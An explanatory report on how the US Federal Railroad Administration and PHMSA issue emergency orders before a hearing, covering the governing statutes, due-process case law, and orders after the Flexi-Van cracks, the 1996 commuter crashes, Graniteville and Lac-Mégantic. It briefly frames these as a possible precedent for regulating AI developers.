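# Federal Railroad Administration and PHMSA emergency orders after rail and pipeline disasters, and what they suggest for AI developers

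## How US transport agencies can issue an order before a hearing

An emergency order is a binding government order that takes effect without a prior hearing, because waiting for one would leave people exposed to serious harm. In the United States, the Secretary of Transportation can issue these orders to railroads, firms that ship or carry dangerous cargo and, since 2016, pipeline operators. The Secretary mostly acts through two agencies of the Department of Transportation (DOT). The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) handles rail safety, and the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) handles pipelines and dangerous cargo. Some emergency orders name a single company, while others bind every firm in a class, such as all railroads. The best-known industry-wide orders followed the derailment of an oil train in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, which killed 47 people in July 2013.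 They are also a working precedent for how a government might act as quickly toward the companies that train the most capable AI models.

The argument for issuing an order before a hearing is that the ordinary process can take too long. Under the U.S. Code's *General authority* section on rail safety, DOT must hold a hearing, with an opportunity for oral presentation, before it makes a regulation or issues an ordinary order, and a proceeding may last up to 12 months. If inspectors have already found a danger, people near the track remain at risk throughout. An emergency order shifts the burden of delay to the firm, which must change or stop what it is doing while it argues its case. If the agency turns out to be wrong, the order can be lifted after a hearing a month later, whereas a fatal derailment can't be undone.

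### How an emergency order differs from other tools

A regulation can also bind a whole industry, and it stays in force until the agency repeals it. Issuing one takes time because the agency has to publish a proposal, take comments and answer them. An emergency order skips those steps, but it can address only the danger that justified it, and only while that danger lasts.

A fine punishes a firm for a past violation, whereas an emergency order governs what happens next and does not require a violation. For hazardous cargo, section 5123 of the U.S. Code's *Title 49* allows DOT to fine a firm only for a knowing violation, and only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Before any adjustment for inflation, the maximum is $75,000 per violation, or $175,000 if someone dies or suffers severe injury or illness, or if property damage is substantial. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's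 *Civil Penalties Schedules & Guidelines* page, FRA can fine a firm for breaking a statute, a regulation or an order, so an emergency order immediately creates a new duty backed by the threat of a fine. FRA's enforcement policy, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), lists alternatives to a fine that range from a warning up to an emergency order.

A safety advisory can appear in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, as fast as an emergency order, but it is not legally binding. On a web page archived in 2009, the Federal Railroad Administration described advisories as guidance that usually includes recommendations for railroads, shippers or equipment makers. Advisories appeal to the agency because they require no finding of an emergency and give nobody an order to challenge.

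A court can quickly grant a binding injunction, but the agency must first persuade a judge. Until 2005, an injunction was DOT's only way to stop an imminent danger from hazardous cargo.

### The railroad power

Congress gave DOT emergency power over railroads in 1970 and restated it in 1980. The power is now in 49 U.S.C. 20104. To use it, the Secretary must find, through testing, inspection, investigation or research, that an unsafe condition or practice, or a combination of them, is causing an "emergency situation" with a hazard of death, personal injury or significant harm to the environment. Congress added environmental harm in 2008.

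Congress did not define "emergency situation" here. The neighboring section 20103 defines the phrase to cover floods, earthquakes, terrorist acts and similar disasters, but that definition applies only to temporary waivers of safety rules. FRA therefore has considerable room to decide what counts as an emergency on the railroads. The danger need not be new, and the practice that causes it may have been legal before the order.

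The Secretary may order "restrictions and prohibitions" that may be necessary to abate the situation. Read literally, this covers stopping or limiting an activity, and it fits poorly with an order to build something or to pay someone. But a prohibition can carry conditions that require action. For example, an order forbidding railroads to run trains over a certain type of bridge until an engineer has inspected it would, in practice, require an inspection. An order can also be very narrow. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Issuance and review of emergency order* section, FRA's Administrator may use an emergency order to take one identified stretch of track out of service.

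Each order must describe the condition or practice that prompted it and explain how a firm can obtain relief. If a firm petitions for review, the Secretary must offer formal adjudication under section 554 of Title 5, a trial-like process with evidence and a decision on the record.

The statute also has a 30-day rule, under which an order lapses only if someone has petitioned for review, the review is unfinished 30 days after the date of the order, and the Secretary has not decided in writing that the emergency still exists. If nobody petitions, the order can run for as long as the emergency does. The 30 days run from the date of the order, not the petition, so a railroad that petitions on day 25 leaves the government five days to finish a formal hearing or make the written finding. Congress set no deadline for petitions and did not say what happens when one arrives after day 30.

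FRA's own procedures allow more time for review than the statute's 30 days. The petition goes to FRA's Chief Counsel, and FRA immediately contacts the petitioner to arrange a conference, according to the text of the rule on FindLaw. If the dispute goes to a hearing, the hearing begins within 14 days of the request. FRA has up to three months from receipt of the petition to decide it, and the order remains in force in the meantime unless the Administrator stays or modifies it, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). Since a statute overrides a regulation, FRA can keep an order in force through a review of that length only with the written finding. The presiding officer may be an administrative law judge or, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the FRA Administrator, who may well have signed the order. FRA adopted these hearing rules in 1979 as a stopgap, and the eCFR's *General*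 section on them still contained the word "interim" in August 2026.

Congress also provided for cases where the agency sees a danger and does nothing. A railroad employee who may face imminent physical injury on the job because the Secretary failed to issue an order "without any reasonable basis" can sue in federal district court to compel one. The employee's authorized representative, which in practice could be a union, can also sue. The test is hard to meet because the agency wins if it had any reasonable basis for not issuing the order. Only employees have this right, so a family living beside the track cannot use it, even though a derailment may threaten them more than it threatens the crew.

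### The hazardous-cargo power

DOT's emergency power over dangerous cargo is much newer. According to PHMSA's *Hazardous Materials* (2011) rule, before 2005 DOT could act against an imminent hazard only by asking the Justice Department to sue for a restraining order or preliminary injunction. This rarely worked because a truck or train usually finished its trip before a judge could rule, and by then the danger had either passed or caused harm.

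The Hazardous Materials Transportation Safety and Security Reauthorization Act of 2005 let DOT issue the order itself. Much of the debate around the law was about whether inspectors could open packages they suspected of hiding dangerous goods, but PHMSA regarded emergency orders as the part "most transformative to DOT's enforcement programs". Congress wanted temporary procedures within 60 days and final ones within a year. PHMSA proposed its procedures in October 2008 and published the final version in March 2011, more than four years late. They were still in force in August 2026, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Department of Transportation Hazardous Material Procedural Regulations*. The 29 months from proposal to publication give some idea of how long ordinary rulemaking can take when the subject is not urgent, even for a rule that, by PHMSA's account, placed no new compliance costs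 on industry.

Under subsection (d) of 49 U.S.C. 5121, *Administrative*, the Secretary may act on a violation of the hazardous-materials rules or on an unsafe condition or practice after an inspection, investigation, testing or research. As PHMSA reads this, the condition or practice need not break any existing rule. It must, however, constitute or be causing an imminent hazard, so the reach of the power depends largely on how section 5102 of *Title 49* defines that term.

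The definition of "imminent hazard" begins with "the existence of a condition relating to hazardous material". The word "condition" is broad enough to cover a leaking drum, a badly designed tank car or a habit of mislabeling cargo, whether or not anyone is at fault.

The condition must present "a substantial likelihood" of harm. A remote possibility is not enough, but Congress gave no percentage and did not require that harm be more likely than not. It also wrote that the harm "may occur" rather than "will occur", which loosens the test a little further.

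The listed harms are death, serious illness, severe personal injury and "a substantial endangerment" to health, property or the environment. Because an endangerment is itself a risk, DOT can act when people are likely to be in danger, without having to show that the danger will lead to injury. The railroad list does not include property.

Finally, the harm must be likely to occur "before the reasonably foreseeable completion date of a formal proceeding" to reduce the risk. "Imminent" here means likely to happen before the slower procedure could prevent it, even if the harm is not about to happen in the everyday sense. An agency hearing counts as a formal proceeding, because an earlier version of the definition referred to an "administrative hearing or other formal proceeding" and the drafters who recodified the law in 1994 dropped the first words as surplus. The hazardous-materials chapter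 does not set a length for formal proceedings. If the 12-month limit for rail safety proceedings is a fair guide, a harm likely to occur eight months from now can be an imminent hazard today.

As an invented example, suppose a type of tank car has a 5 percent chance each month of causing a deadly fire somewhere in the country. The chance of a fire in the next week is about 1 percent, which few people would call imminent. Over a 12-month proceeding, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent, which looks like a substantial likelihood. If DOT could complete the proceeding in one month, the chance would be only 5 percent, and the case for an emergency order would be much weaker. Oddly, this means that more hazards qualify for emergency procedures when an agency's ordinary procedures are slower.

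In the preamble to its 2011 rule, PHMSA defined the test more strictly than Congress had, as covering a condition likely to cause serious harm "if not discontinued immediately". That wording is close to the test for unsafe trucking companies, and it would probably exclude the harm eight months away. However, the binding text of the rule repeats the statutory definition, so the better reading of the law allows the longer horizon. A cautious agency might still prefer to issue orders that satisfy both versions.

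The definition is also older than the power to issue an order before a hearing. A DOT regulation from 1983, reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, let the agency's lawyers sue when death or severe injury was substantially likely before a hearing "or formal proceeding" could be completed. In 2005 Congress kept the threshold almost unchanged but let the agency, rather than a judge, apply it first. DOT can still go to court.

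Once DOT finds an imminent hazard, it can impose restrictions, prohibitions, recalls or out-of-service orders (which bar moving a vehicle or container until it meets set conditions), "but only to the extent necessary to abate the imminent hazard". PHMSA interprets this as requiring orders to be narrowly tailored to a specific danger. When some shippers worried that a single inspector might shut them down, PHMSA answered that at least two levels of officials above the inspector would review each order, in consultation with agency lawyers. It expected an order about a leaking package to take almost no time, and one recalling defective containers to take several hours or days.

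A firm has 20 calendar days from the date of the order to petition for review. Under the 2011 rule, the petition must identify each part of the order that the firm wants changed, and a firm that wants a formal hearing must also state which material facts it disputes. If the firm does not request a formal hearing, PHMSA's Chief Safety Officer decides the matter on paper within 30 days. In a formal hearing, an administrative law judge hears the case and issues a recommendation within 25 days of the petition. Either side then has one day to seek reconsideration, and the Chief Safety Officer must finish by day 30. The firm can then go to a federal court of appeals, but an appeal does not suspend the order.

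If DOT misses the 30-day deadline, the order lapses unless the official who issued it determines in writing that the imminent hazard continues. The deadline is therefore weaker than it looks, as it is for railroads, because the agency has to reconsider the order but still decides whether to keep it in force. The 30 days start on the day of the petition, which is later than the railroad clock starts. A firm that takes its full 20 days to petition could wait until about day 50 for a result.

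Neither statute limits an emergency order to a single company or expressly mentions an order to a whole industry. The 2011 procedures suit an order to a single firm better, because they refer throughout to a "recipient" and call for hand delivery, which is hard to do for every oil shipper in the country. But they excuse hand delivery where it is not practicable, and they also require publication in the *Federal Register*. Both statutes require the order to describe a dangerous condition or practice, and hundreds of firms can share a practice.

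### Why the Constitution allows the hearing to come later

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means some kind of hearing first. The Supreme Court set out a balancing test for how much process is due, and when, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about a man who lost his disability benefits before he had an evidentiary hearing. The Court weighed his interest in the benefits, the risk of a mistake and the likely value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the burden of providing those safeguards. It held that a full hearing after the cutoff was enough.

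*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is closer to the transport orders. It concerned a federal law that allowed inspectors to halt dangerous coal mining at once. A lower court had concluded that stopping a mine for 30 days without prior notice or a hearing denied due process, according to a summary in ELR's *Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Ass'n v. Andrus*. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the government may take significant property interests without a prior hearing when "swift action is necessary to protect the public health and safety". It also considered the law's criteria specific enough to limit mistakes. Mine operators could have a later hearing under section 554 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, which also governs review of rail and cargo orders.

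*Hodel* strongly supports the use of both transport powers in an ordinary emergency. Its support is less certain at the outer edge of the cargo definition. If the likely harm is eight months away, a firm could argue that DOT did not need to act so swiftly and had time for at least a short hearing first. DOT's best answers would be a narrow order and a prompt review.

Congress created a similar power over pipelines in 2016, and PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2019) rule sets out the final procedures for using it. The two older powers compare as follows.

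| | Railroads (49 U.S.C. 20104) | Hazardous cargo (49 U.S.C. 5121(d)) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unsafe condition or practice causing an emergency situation, with a hazard of death, injury or significant environmental harm | Violation, or unsafe condition or practice, that is or causes an imminent hazard |
| Whom an order can bind | No class specified; in practice railroads, one or all | Shippers, carriers, container makers and others subject to the hazardous-materials law, one or many |
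| Deadline for review | None for the petition; review due within 30 days of the order | Petition within 20 days of the order; review due within 30 days of the petition |
| What ends the order | The emergency ends, DOT lifts the order, or review is late and the Secretary makes no written finding that the emergency persists | DOT or a reviewer lifts the order, or review is late and DOT makes no written finding that the hazard persists |

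## Early industry-wide rail orders in 1972, 1996 and 2005

Although the railroad statute does not mention industry-wide orders, FRA has issued them from the start. Its first emergency order, in September 1972, applied to "any railroad" using certain freight cars. The practice was four decades old when FRA issued Emergency Order 28, on unattended trains, in 2013. FRA defined the scope of these orders in different ways. Emergency Order 1 covered a type of equipment, Emergency Order 20 (1996) a type of passenger service, and Emergency Order 24 (2005) a task that railroad workers perform by hand.

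### Cracked freight cars in 1972

A Flexi-Van car was a railcar for carrying containers. It consisted mostly of a long central beam, called the center sill, and a platform at each end. Penn Central, a large railroad, had about 1,443 of them and ran about 400 in high-speed mail service. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Emergency Order and Notice Pertaining to Flexi-Van Cars*, inspectors checked Penn Central's cars four times between May and September 1972. On August 30 they found cracked center sills in 32 of 58 cars, and half of the cracked cars were in trains then in operation. On September 7 they found cracks in 17 of 27. Many of the cracks had grown past holes drilled at their ends to stop them from spreading. Other cars had not been repaired, although the agency had already raised the problem with the company.

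All of these cars belonged to two of the five Flexi-Van types, Mark III and Mark IV. On September 20 FRA prohibited railroads from using either type, starting a week later. A car could return to service if an inspection found no crack in its sill and the railroad notified FRA in writing. The railroad then had to inspect the car again at every loading or unloading terminal, and at least every 48 hours. A cracked car could return only after a repair that FRA had approved. Freight cars normally run until someone finds a defect, but this order required an inspection first.

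The order applied to the whole industry, but it mostly affected one firm. Penn Central had 986 of the 1,011 Mark III and IV cars on FRA's list of the fleet, and the Milwaukee Road leased the other 25. FRA cited no inspection of those 25 cars, so its only evidence that the danger extended beyond Penn Central was that they were the same types of car. That was a reasonable inference, since more than half of the cars in the two reported samples had cracks. Freight cars also travel over many companies' tracks, so a ban addressed to Penn Central alone might have left another railroad free to haul the same cars.

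FRA did not know whether the 546 cars of the other three types had the same weakness, so it left them in service, asked their owners to inspect them and report before October 4, and opened an investigation to decide whether the cars needed an order too.

The order had no expiry date, but it stopped applying to each car once it passed inspection or received an approved repair. According to the second amendment to the Federal Railroad Administration's *FRA Emergency Order No. 1*, Penn Central developed a welded repair for three weak points where other parts joined the center sill.

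Other equipment orders soon followed. In December 1972, FRA ordered 272 large tank cars out of service because their shells could crack and leak flammable gas or ammonia, according to an agency newsletter (Federal Railroad Administration, 1972). *Removal of High Carbon Cast Steel Wheels From Service* (Emergency Order 7) required railroads to find and remove every wheel of that kind. *Emergency Order Restricting Handling of Loaded Tank Cars of Flammable Compressed Gas* (Emergency Order 5) instead addressed a practice, the rough handling of tank cars in rail yards, which was already the subject of a regulation proposed in August 1974. FRA used an order as an interim measure before a regulation again in 2005.

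### Passengers in the leading car in 1996

Many commuter trains keep their locomotive at the same end in both directions. On the return trip, the locomotive pushes from the rear while the engineer drives from a cab car, a passenger coach with controls, at the front. In a head-on collision, passengers can then be in the vehicle that is hit first, which is lighter than a locomotive.

Two such trains crashed within a week in February 1996. On February 9, two New Jersey Transit trains collided near Secaucus, killing both engineers and a passenger. On February 16, a Maryland commuter train hit an Amtrak locomotive at Silver Spring. Fuel from the locomotive spilled into the leading cab car and caught fire, and three crew members and eight passengers died. Before the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates such accidents, had determined the cause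 of either crash, early findings suggested that an engineer in each had failed to follow trackside signals.

FRA issued Emergency Order 20 four days after the second crash and faxed it to commuter agencies that night, according to a letter it sent them the next day (Federal Railroad Administration, 1996). The order's main rules applied to trains that carried passengers in the leading car and ran faster than 30 miles per hour on track without a backup for a missed signal (Federal Railroad Administration, *Emergency Order Requiring Enhanced Operating Rules and Plans for Ensuring the Safety*). A backup could be a signal display inside the cab or a system that automatically slowed or stopped the train. The rules also covered self-propelled passenger cars, and freight railroads had to cooperate if affected trains used their lines.

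The first operating rule addressed what seemed to have happened at Silver Spring. The engineer had passed a signal that meant "be ready to stop at the next one", made a scheduled station stop, and then accelerated to about 63 miles per hour. FRA thought the engineer might have forgotten the signal during the stop. Under the rule, an engineer whose train had stopped or slowed below 10 miles per hour had to proceed ready to stop until the next signal was visible and clear. The second rule required the engineer to call out restrictive signals to another crew member, who had to repeat them back. If the engineer did not respond properly, the crew member had to step in and, if necessary, stop the train. Railroads had 10 days to adopt both rules, another 30 to brief every engineer and conductor in person, and 60 to give each of them an unannounced test.

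FRA also ordered all commuter and intercity passenger railroads, whatever their equipment, to mark emergency exits and test a sample of emergency windows within 60 days. It had reason to worry that some people on the Maryland train had tried and failed to escape through the windows.

Finally, operators of trains with passengers in the leading car had 45 days to send FRA an interim safety plan. The plan had to explain when passengers could ride there, and review crew fatigue, road crossings and any technology that the operator could add quickly. Passengers and employees had to have a chance to comment. FRA warned that, depending on what it learned, it might prohibit "one or more railroads" from carrying passengers in the leading car on track without a backup system. The plans therefore gave FRA a way to follow its common rules with tougher limits for the operators that needed them.

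The evidence of a shared danger was stronger than in 1972 in one respect, because the two crashes involved different railroads. FRA also cited four earlier accidents, going back to 1981, but it attributed one to a dispatcher's error and two to faulty signals or crossing equipment. Only the fourth, which killed seven people at Gary, Indiana, in 1993, involved an engineer who failed to observe signals, which the new operating rules were meant to catch. FRA also conceded that there was no evidence that trains with passengers in front had more than their share of accidents. It argued instead that a frontal collision would be worse for the people on board, and that on some track a single forgotten signal could cause one. This is a weaker basis for an emergency than a rising accident rate, although it was probably enough for rules that delayed passengers only slightly.

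FRA amended the order nine days after issuing it, following talks with the railroads. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Clarification of Emergency Order Requiring Enhanced Operating Rules and Plans* (1996) limited the first operating rule to the stretches of track just before junctions and other controlled points, where both crashes had happened. The original order would have slowed trains after almost every station stop. In exchange, FRA capped the reduced speed at 40 miles per hour and required signs to remind engineers of the rule. The original order had also required railroads to test every window on a type of car if one window failed. The amendment replaced this with standard statistical sampling at a 95 percent confidence level. It also gave railroads two more days to adopt the operating rules.

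In 1998 FRA issued a rule on emergency preparedness that superseded the order's requirements for exits, but the order's two operating rules lasted much longer. After a deadly derailment at Glendale, California, in 2005, Congress asked FRA to review them, and FRA's *Report to the House and Senate Appropriations Committees* (2006) still treated them as current. FRA judged that they appeared to work for the situations they were designed for but left others uncovered. For example, the first rule had not applied in two derailments near Chicago, because the signal involved required a lower speed but not the very slow running that the rule was meant to protect. FRA planned to have an advisory group look at that gap.

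An emergency order that stays in force for ten years is not necessarily unlawful. But FRA turned the exit requirements into a regulation in about two years, and it could presumably have done the same with the operating rules. Because it left them in an emergency order, two lasting rules for the industry never went through public comment.

### Hand-operated switches in 2005

A switch is the movable section of track that sends a train onto one track or another. On lines without signals, which railroaders call dark territory, crews often move switches by hand. If a crew leaves a switch set for a side track, the next train on the main line may turn onto the side track at full speed, with no warning to its engineer.

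On January 6, 2005, a Norfolk Southern freight train traveling at about 47 miles per hour in Graniteville, South Carolina, ran onto an industrial track and hit a parked train, and a tank car of chlorine broke open. The gas killed the engineer and eight other people. About 554 people with breathing trouble went to hospitals, and about 5,400 had to leave their homes for 9 to 13 days, according to the NTSB's findings in the Federal Railroad Administration's *Railroad Operating Rules* (2008). The NTSB concluded that the parked train's crew had failed to reset the switch after finishing work. That broke Norfolk Southern's rules but no federal requirement.

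Before it issued an emergency order, FRA on January 10 published *Notice of Safety Advisory 2005–01; Position of Switches in Non-Signaled Territory* (2005), which urged railroads to tighten their rules. It also decided to start work on a regulation. The advisory recommended better communication within crews and with dispatchers, more training, and a form for crews to record the position of each switch they moved. Several railroads had begun to change their rules in late 2004, and FRA wanted to give the others the chance to change theirs voluntarily.

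A similar accident happened in Alabama the day after the advisory appeared, and a minor one in Tennessee in February, but there were no others until July. FRA credited the advisory with a respite of nearly six months, though the evidence for this is modest. There had been eight such accidents in 2004. If they had continued at random at that rate, there would have been about four between January 12 and July 6 on average, and the chance of one or none would have been roughly 10 percent. FRA also chose those dates after seeing when the accidents happened, which weakens the evidence a little more.

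In July two trains ran through wrongly set switches in Oregon and Minnesota. The consequences were minor, and FRA did not consider this an emergency. Then three worse accidents happened within 28 days, in Kansas, California and Texas. In the last, on September 15, a Union Pacific train hit a standing train at Shepherd, Texas, and killed its engineer. Of the 13 cars that derailed from the moving train, 11 contained hazardous materials. None leaked, but local authorities evacuated 500 people.

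FRA issued Emergency Order 24 on October 19, more than nine months after Graniteville and 34 days after the Texas crash. In the Federal Register notice, *Emergency Order Requiring Special Handling, Instruction and Testing of Railroad Operating Rules* (2005), FRA explained that it had considered a second advisory but thought it might bring only another temporary pause. It also concluded that it could not rely on employees to follow company rules that it had no power to enforce. Much of the order repeated the first advisory's recommendations, but a railroad or individual worker who ignored the order could now be fined up to $27,000.

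FRA also explained why it had not limited the order to the railroads with recent accidents. The nine accidents of 2005 involved four major railroads and four smaller ones, and similar accidents had occurred on five other small railroads since 2000. Of the 27 accidents in those six years, 11 involved at least one train carrying hazardous materials. Railroads of all sizes used similar switches and practices, and many had large numbers of inexperienced workers. FRA thus had much better evidence of a shared danger than it had in 1972 or 1996. The trend in casualties was less informative, because Graniteville accounted for 9 of the 10 deaths in 2005 and 630 of the 640 injuries that FRA counted.

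The order required railroads to train every affected worker and give each one a copy. Crews had to lock main-line switches in their normal position after use, fill in the switch form, and confirm switch positions with the dispatcher before giving up their right to occupy the track. FRA estimated that the order would cover 685 railroads and 100,000 employees, and would take about 106,000 hours of paperwork and training a year. It estimated that the initial training would cost $4.7 million. Railroads had until November 22 to comply.

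A railroad was automatically exempt if it already had an equally safe method, such as indicators that showed approaching trains a switch's position or a rule that trains approach every such switch ready to stop. Others could apply for special approval of an alternative at least as safe as the order.

Railroads and unions soon raised practical problems. On November 4 the Federal Railroad Administration (2005) posted answers online and promised more flexibility. It made the changes official in an amendment signed on November 18, four days before the deadline. The main concession let a railroad claim the automatic exemption for a single stretch of line, where previously its whole system had to qualify. Crews could also use hand signals instead of radio where these were just as clear, and one supervisor could complete the form for a whole track gang. As in 1996, the changes came out of informal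 discussions, without a formal hearing.

FRA refused to drop the dispatcher's check that both the engineer and the conductor had initialed the form. It also rejected a union proposal to stop crews from handing an open switch over to another train's crew. Recent accidents had generally not involved such handovers, so FRA did not think the change was necessary to end the emergency. The amendment showed some signs of haste. FRA wrote in its explanation that training completed before the order was "insufficient", but in the amended text it called the same training "sufficient". The next sentence makes it fairly clear that this was a mistake, but a railroad could have quoted the error to avoid retraining its workers.

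The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen (BLET) objected more broadly that railroads too often blamed workers for accidents caused by the companies' own operating and work rules, and that FRA had yet to address fatigue, work schedules, staff shortages and flawed operating rules. It also criticized the railroads for not investing in equipment that could warn crews about a switch's position. The order did little about fatigue or staffing. It did not require railroads to install warning equipment, but it gave them a reason to by exempting those that did from the paperwork.

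FRA's advisory committee of railroads, unions and other groups met monthly but could not agree on a draft of the permanent regulation, and FRA published its own proposal in October 2006. FRA had hoped to finish the regulation soon after that, but it did not issue the final rule until February 2008. The rule replaced the emergency order on April 14, more than three years after Graniteville. The order had been in effect for the last two and a half of those years.

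The regulation kept the order's requirements for training, communication and testing, and extended them to other common mistakes, such as leaving cars too close to an adjacent track. It dropped the requirement to use the switch form, probably the order's most unpopular, though railroads could still choose to use it. FRA decided the form was redundant if crews had to confirm each switch's position aloud before leaving it. The NTSB also doubted that forms were enough, because it had investigated accidents in which crews filled in similar forms for signals and missed the signals anyway.

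## Emergency Order 28 on unattended trains after Lac-Mégantic

In July 2013 a parked oil train rolled away and destroyed much of the center of Lac-Mégantic, a Quebec town about 30 miles from the US border. Twenty-seven days later, on August 2, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) responded with Emergency Order 28, *Emergency Order Establishing Additional Requirements for Attendance and Securement* (2013), on how US railroads park trains that carry dangerous cargo. The order relied on preliminary facts and still listed five people as missing. A year later, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB), the country's counterpart to the NTSB, gave a much fuller account of the causes in *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*.

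### How the train ran away

Air brakes need compressed air from a running locomotive, and they weaken as air leaks out after the engine stops. Hand brakes are mechanical and hold without air. A worker sets them by turning a wheel on each car, which presses the brake shoes against the car's wheels. Canadian and US rules therefore both required crews to set enough hand brakes to hold a parked train without the air brakes.

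At about 10:50 p.m. on July 5, a Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway (MMA) train stopped for the night at Nantes, seven miles uphill from Lac-Mégantic. Its 72 tank cars held about 7.7 million liters of crude oil from North Dakota. The engineer, who was the only crew member, parked on the main track, on a descending grade. FRA's order listed the grade as 1.2 percent, but the TSB later found that it averaged 0.92 percent under the train.

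The engineer set seven hand brakes, on the five locomotives and two other cars, and shut down every locomotive except the first. The next step was to release all the air brakes and check that the hand brakes alone could hold the train. The engineer released the air brakes that work on the whole train but left on a separate set that works only on the locomotives. The train stayed still, which showed only that the hand brakes and the locomotives' air brakes were enough when combined.

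Meanwhile the lead locomotive was giving off heavy black and white smoke. Eight months earlier, MMA's repair shop had patched its engine with an epoxy-like material too weak for the job, and oil was now collecting in the turbocharger. The engineer and a traffic controller in Maine agreed to deal with the problem in the morning. The taxi driver who came for the engineer noticed oil droplets landing on the windshield and questioned leaving the locomotive in that condition, but the engineer left it running.

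At 11:40 p.m. someone called 911 to report a fire on the train. Firefighters cut off the engine's fuel to put it out, then switched off the electrical breakers in the cab. Both steps followed railway instructions. MMA sent a track foreman who had no background in operating locomotives. Nobody started another engine, and soon everyone left.

The TSB calculated that the train needed about 146,700 pounds of braking force to stay in place. The hand brakes supplied about 48,600 pounds, a third of that, and the locomotives' air brakes initially added 215,500. With the engines off, the air pressure fell by about 1 pound per square inch per minute, too slowly to trigger the air brakes on every car, which would have taken a drop of about 3 pounds per minute. At 12:58 a.m., an hour after the shutdown, the locomotives' air brakes were down to about 97,400 pounds. The total braking force was then 146,000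 pounds, slightly less than needed, and the train began to roll.

The train reached 65 miles per hour and derailed 17 minutes after it began to roll, on a curve in the town where the limit was 15. Sixty-three tank cars left the track and spilled about 6 million liters of oil, which caught fire and exploded. The disaster killed 47 people, forced about 2,000 from their homes and destroyed 40 buildings. The locomotives had separated from the cars and stopped on a slope beyond the town. About 90 minutes later, while emergency crews worked below, some of the locomotives rolled back toward downtown and hit the others.

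### What the investigators found

The TSB identified 18 causes and contributing factors. It estimated that the engineer would have needed 18 to 26 hand brakes, depending on how hard each one was turned, or 15 to 20 after allowing for the air brakes used to stop the train. MMA's chart set a minimum of nine for a train of that length, so following it would not have been enough. Only a proper test would have exposed the problem. MMA had never examined the engineer on how to do the test, and some of its other engineers also left the locomotives' air brakes on. This practice had not caused a runaway at Nantes before because a locomotive had always been left running overnight.

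Several backups were also missing. Switching off the breakers would normally have applied the brakes throughout the train, but a previous owner had wired the lead locomotive's safety device differently. Two other locomotives could restart themselves when air pressure fell, but the engineer had shut them down by hand, unaware that MMA wanted them left on. A siding next to the main track had a derail, a device that forces runaway cars off the track, but MMA was using that siding to store other cars.

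The TSB attributed much of this to MMA's weak training and safety culture, but it also faulted Transport Canada, the government department that regulates railways. Its Quebec office had rated MMA as a higher-risk company for several years but did not always make sure that MMA fixed recurring problems. The disaster "was not caused by one single person, action or organization", according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*.

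### Canada's emergency directive

On July 23, ten days before FRA acted, Transport Canada issued an emergency directive to all railway companies operating in Canada, acknowledging that it did not yet know the cause of the accident. The directive set rules for locking cabs, for hand brakes and air brakes, and for when crews had to stay with locomotives attached to tank cars of dangerous goods. It also banned one-person crews on trains carrying such goods.

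A companion order required the railways to write permanent operating rules on the same subjects. Their trade association submitted a draft in November, and Transport Canada accepted it on December 26, less than six months after the accident. In October 2014, another Transport Canada directive replaced the requirement for a "sufficient" number of hand brakes with specific numbers based on a train's weight and the slope of the track.

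FRA did not copy the ban on one-person crews. It addressed crew size in a safety advisory, which it issued jointly with PHMSA on the same day as Emergency Order 28, and asked its advisory committee to study the matter. The advisory made eight recommendations, including better testing of crude oil. (The oil at Lac-Mégantic was in a lower danger category on its shipping papers than it should have been.)

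FRA's caution about crew size looks reasonable given the TSB's later findings. In a trial with a similar train, shutting down four locomotives and setting 18 hand brakes took a little over 17 minutes, which the TSB considered manageable for one person. The TSB could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the accident. A second person might still have pressed harder about the smoke, but that is a guess and a weak basis for an emergency rule.

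### What Emergency Order 28 required

The strictest parts of the order applied to trains or groups of cars with at least one of two kinds of load:

- five or more tank cars of materials that are poisonous to inhale, such as chlorine or ammonia
- 20 or more cars or portable tanks of those materials, flammable gases or liquids, certain explosives or other listed substances, in any combination

Railroads could not leave such a train unattended on a main track or a siding outside a yard unless they had a written plan. The plan had to identify the specific places and circumstances in which the railroad would leave trains unattended and give a safety justification for each.

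If the plan allowed a crew to leave a train unattended, the crew had to lock the cab of the controlling locomotive or remove its reverser, the handle that sets the direction of travel. The crew also had to tell the dispatcher how many hand brakes it had set, the train's weight and length, the slope of the track, the weather and the type of equipment. The dispatcher had to record this information, and then the dispatcher or another qualified employee had to confirm that the brakes met the railroad's requirements.

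Other parts of the order applied regardless of cargo. Railroads had to review how many hand brakes they required on unattended trains and how crews checked that the number was enough. Crews had to discuss securement, meaning the steps that keep a parked train from rolling away, before any job that involved it. If emergency responders had been on, under or between any equipment, a qualified employee had to inspect it before the railroad left it unattended again.

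The requirement to inspect a train after emergency responders have visited it fits the accident best. A qualified employee at Nantes would probably have noticed that no engine was running and that the hand brakes alone now had to hold the train. The report to the dispatcher is a less certain safeguard. The controller on duty in Quebec was a qualified engineer who had parked trains at Nantes, and he might have objected to seven hand brakes when MMA's chart required nine. But nine would have failed too, so the report would have helped only if it led the controller to ask about the hand brake test, or if MMA had already corrected its chart. The rule on locked cabs addressed a different risk. The cab at Nantes was unlocked, but the TSB found no evidence that an intruder had entered it.

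Railroads had to begin work at once and finish by September 1, 30 days after the order. The statute's 30-day clock for review also starts on the date of the order, so a railroad that petitioned immediately could, in theory, have had a decision by the time full compliance was due. The delay seems somewhat inconsistent with FRA's description of the hazard as "immediate", but railroads needed time to write the plans and train everyone.

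### Plans that FRA reviews but does not approve

FRA required every railroad to notify it before using a plan and to produce the plan on request, but said it did not "intend to grant approval to any plan". If FRA later found a plan's justification inadequate, the railroad had to keep its trains attended until it corrected the plan.

This design spared FRA from having to judge hundreds of plans in a month or make railroads guard parked trains while they waited for an answer. It also left responsibility with the railroad, which could not defend a badly chosen site by citing FRA's approval. But a bad plan could remain in use until FRA happened to examine it, and the order set no schedule for reviews. A company like MMA might well have listed Nantes as a suitable site, since it had parked trains there for months without trouble.

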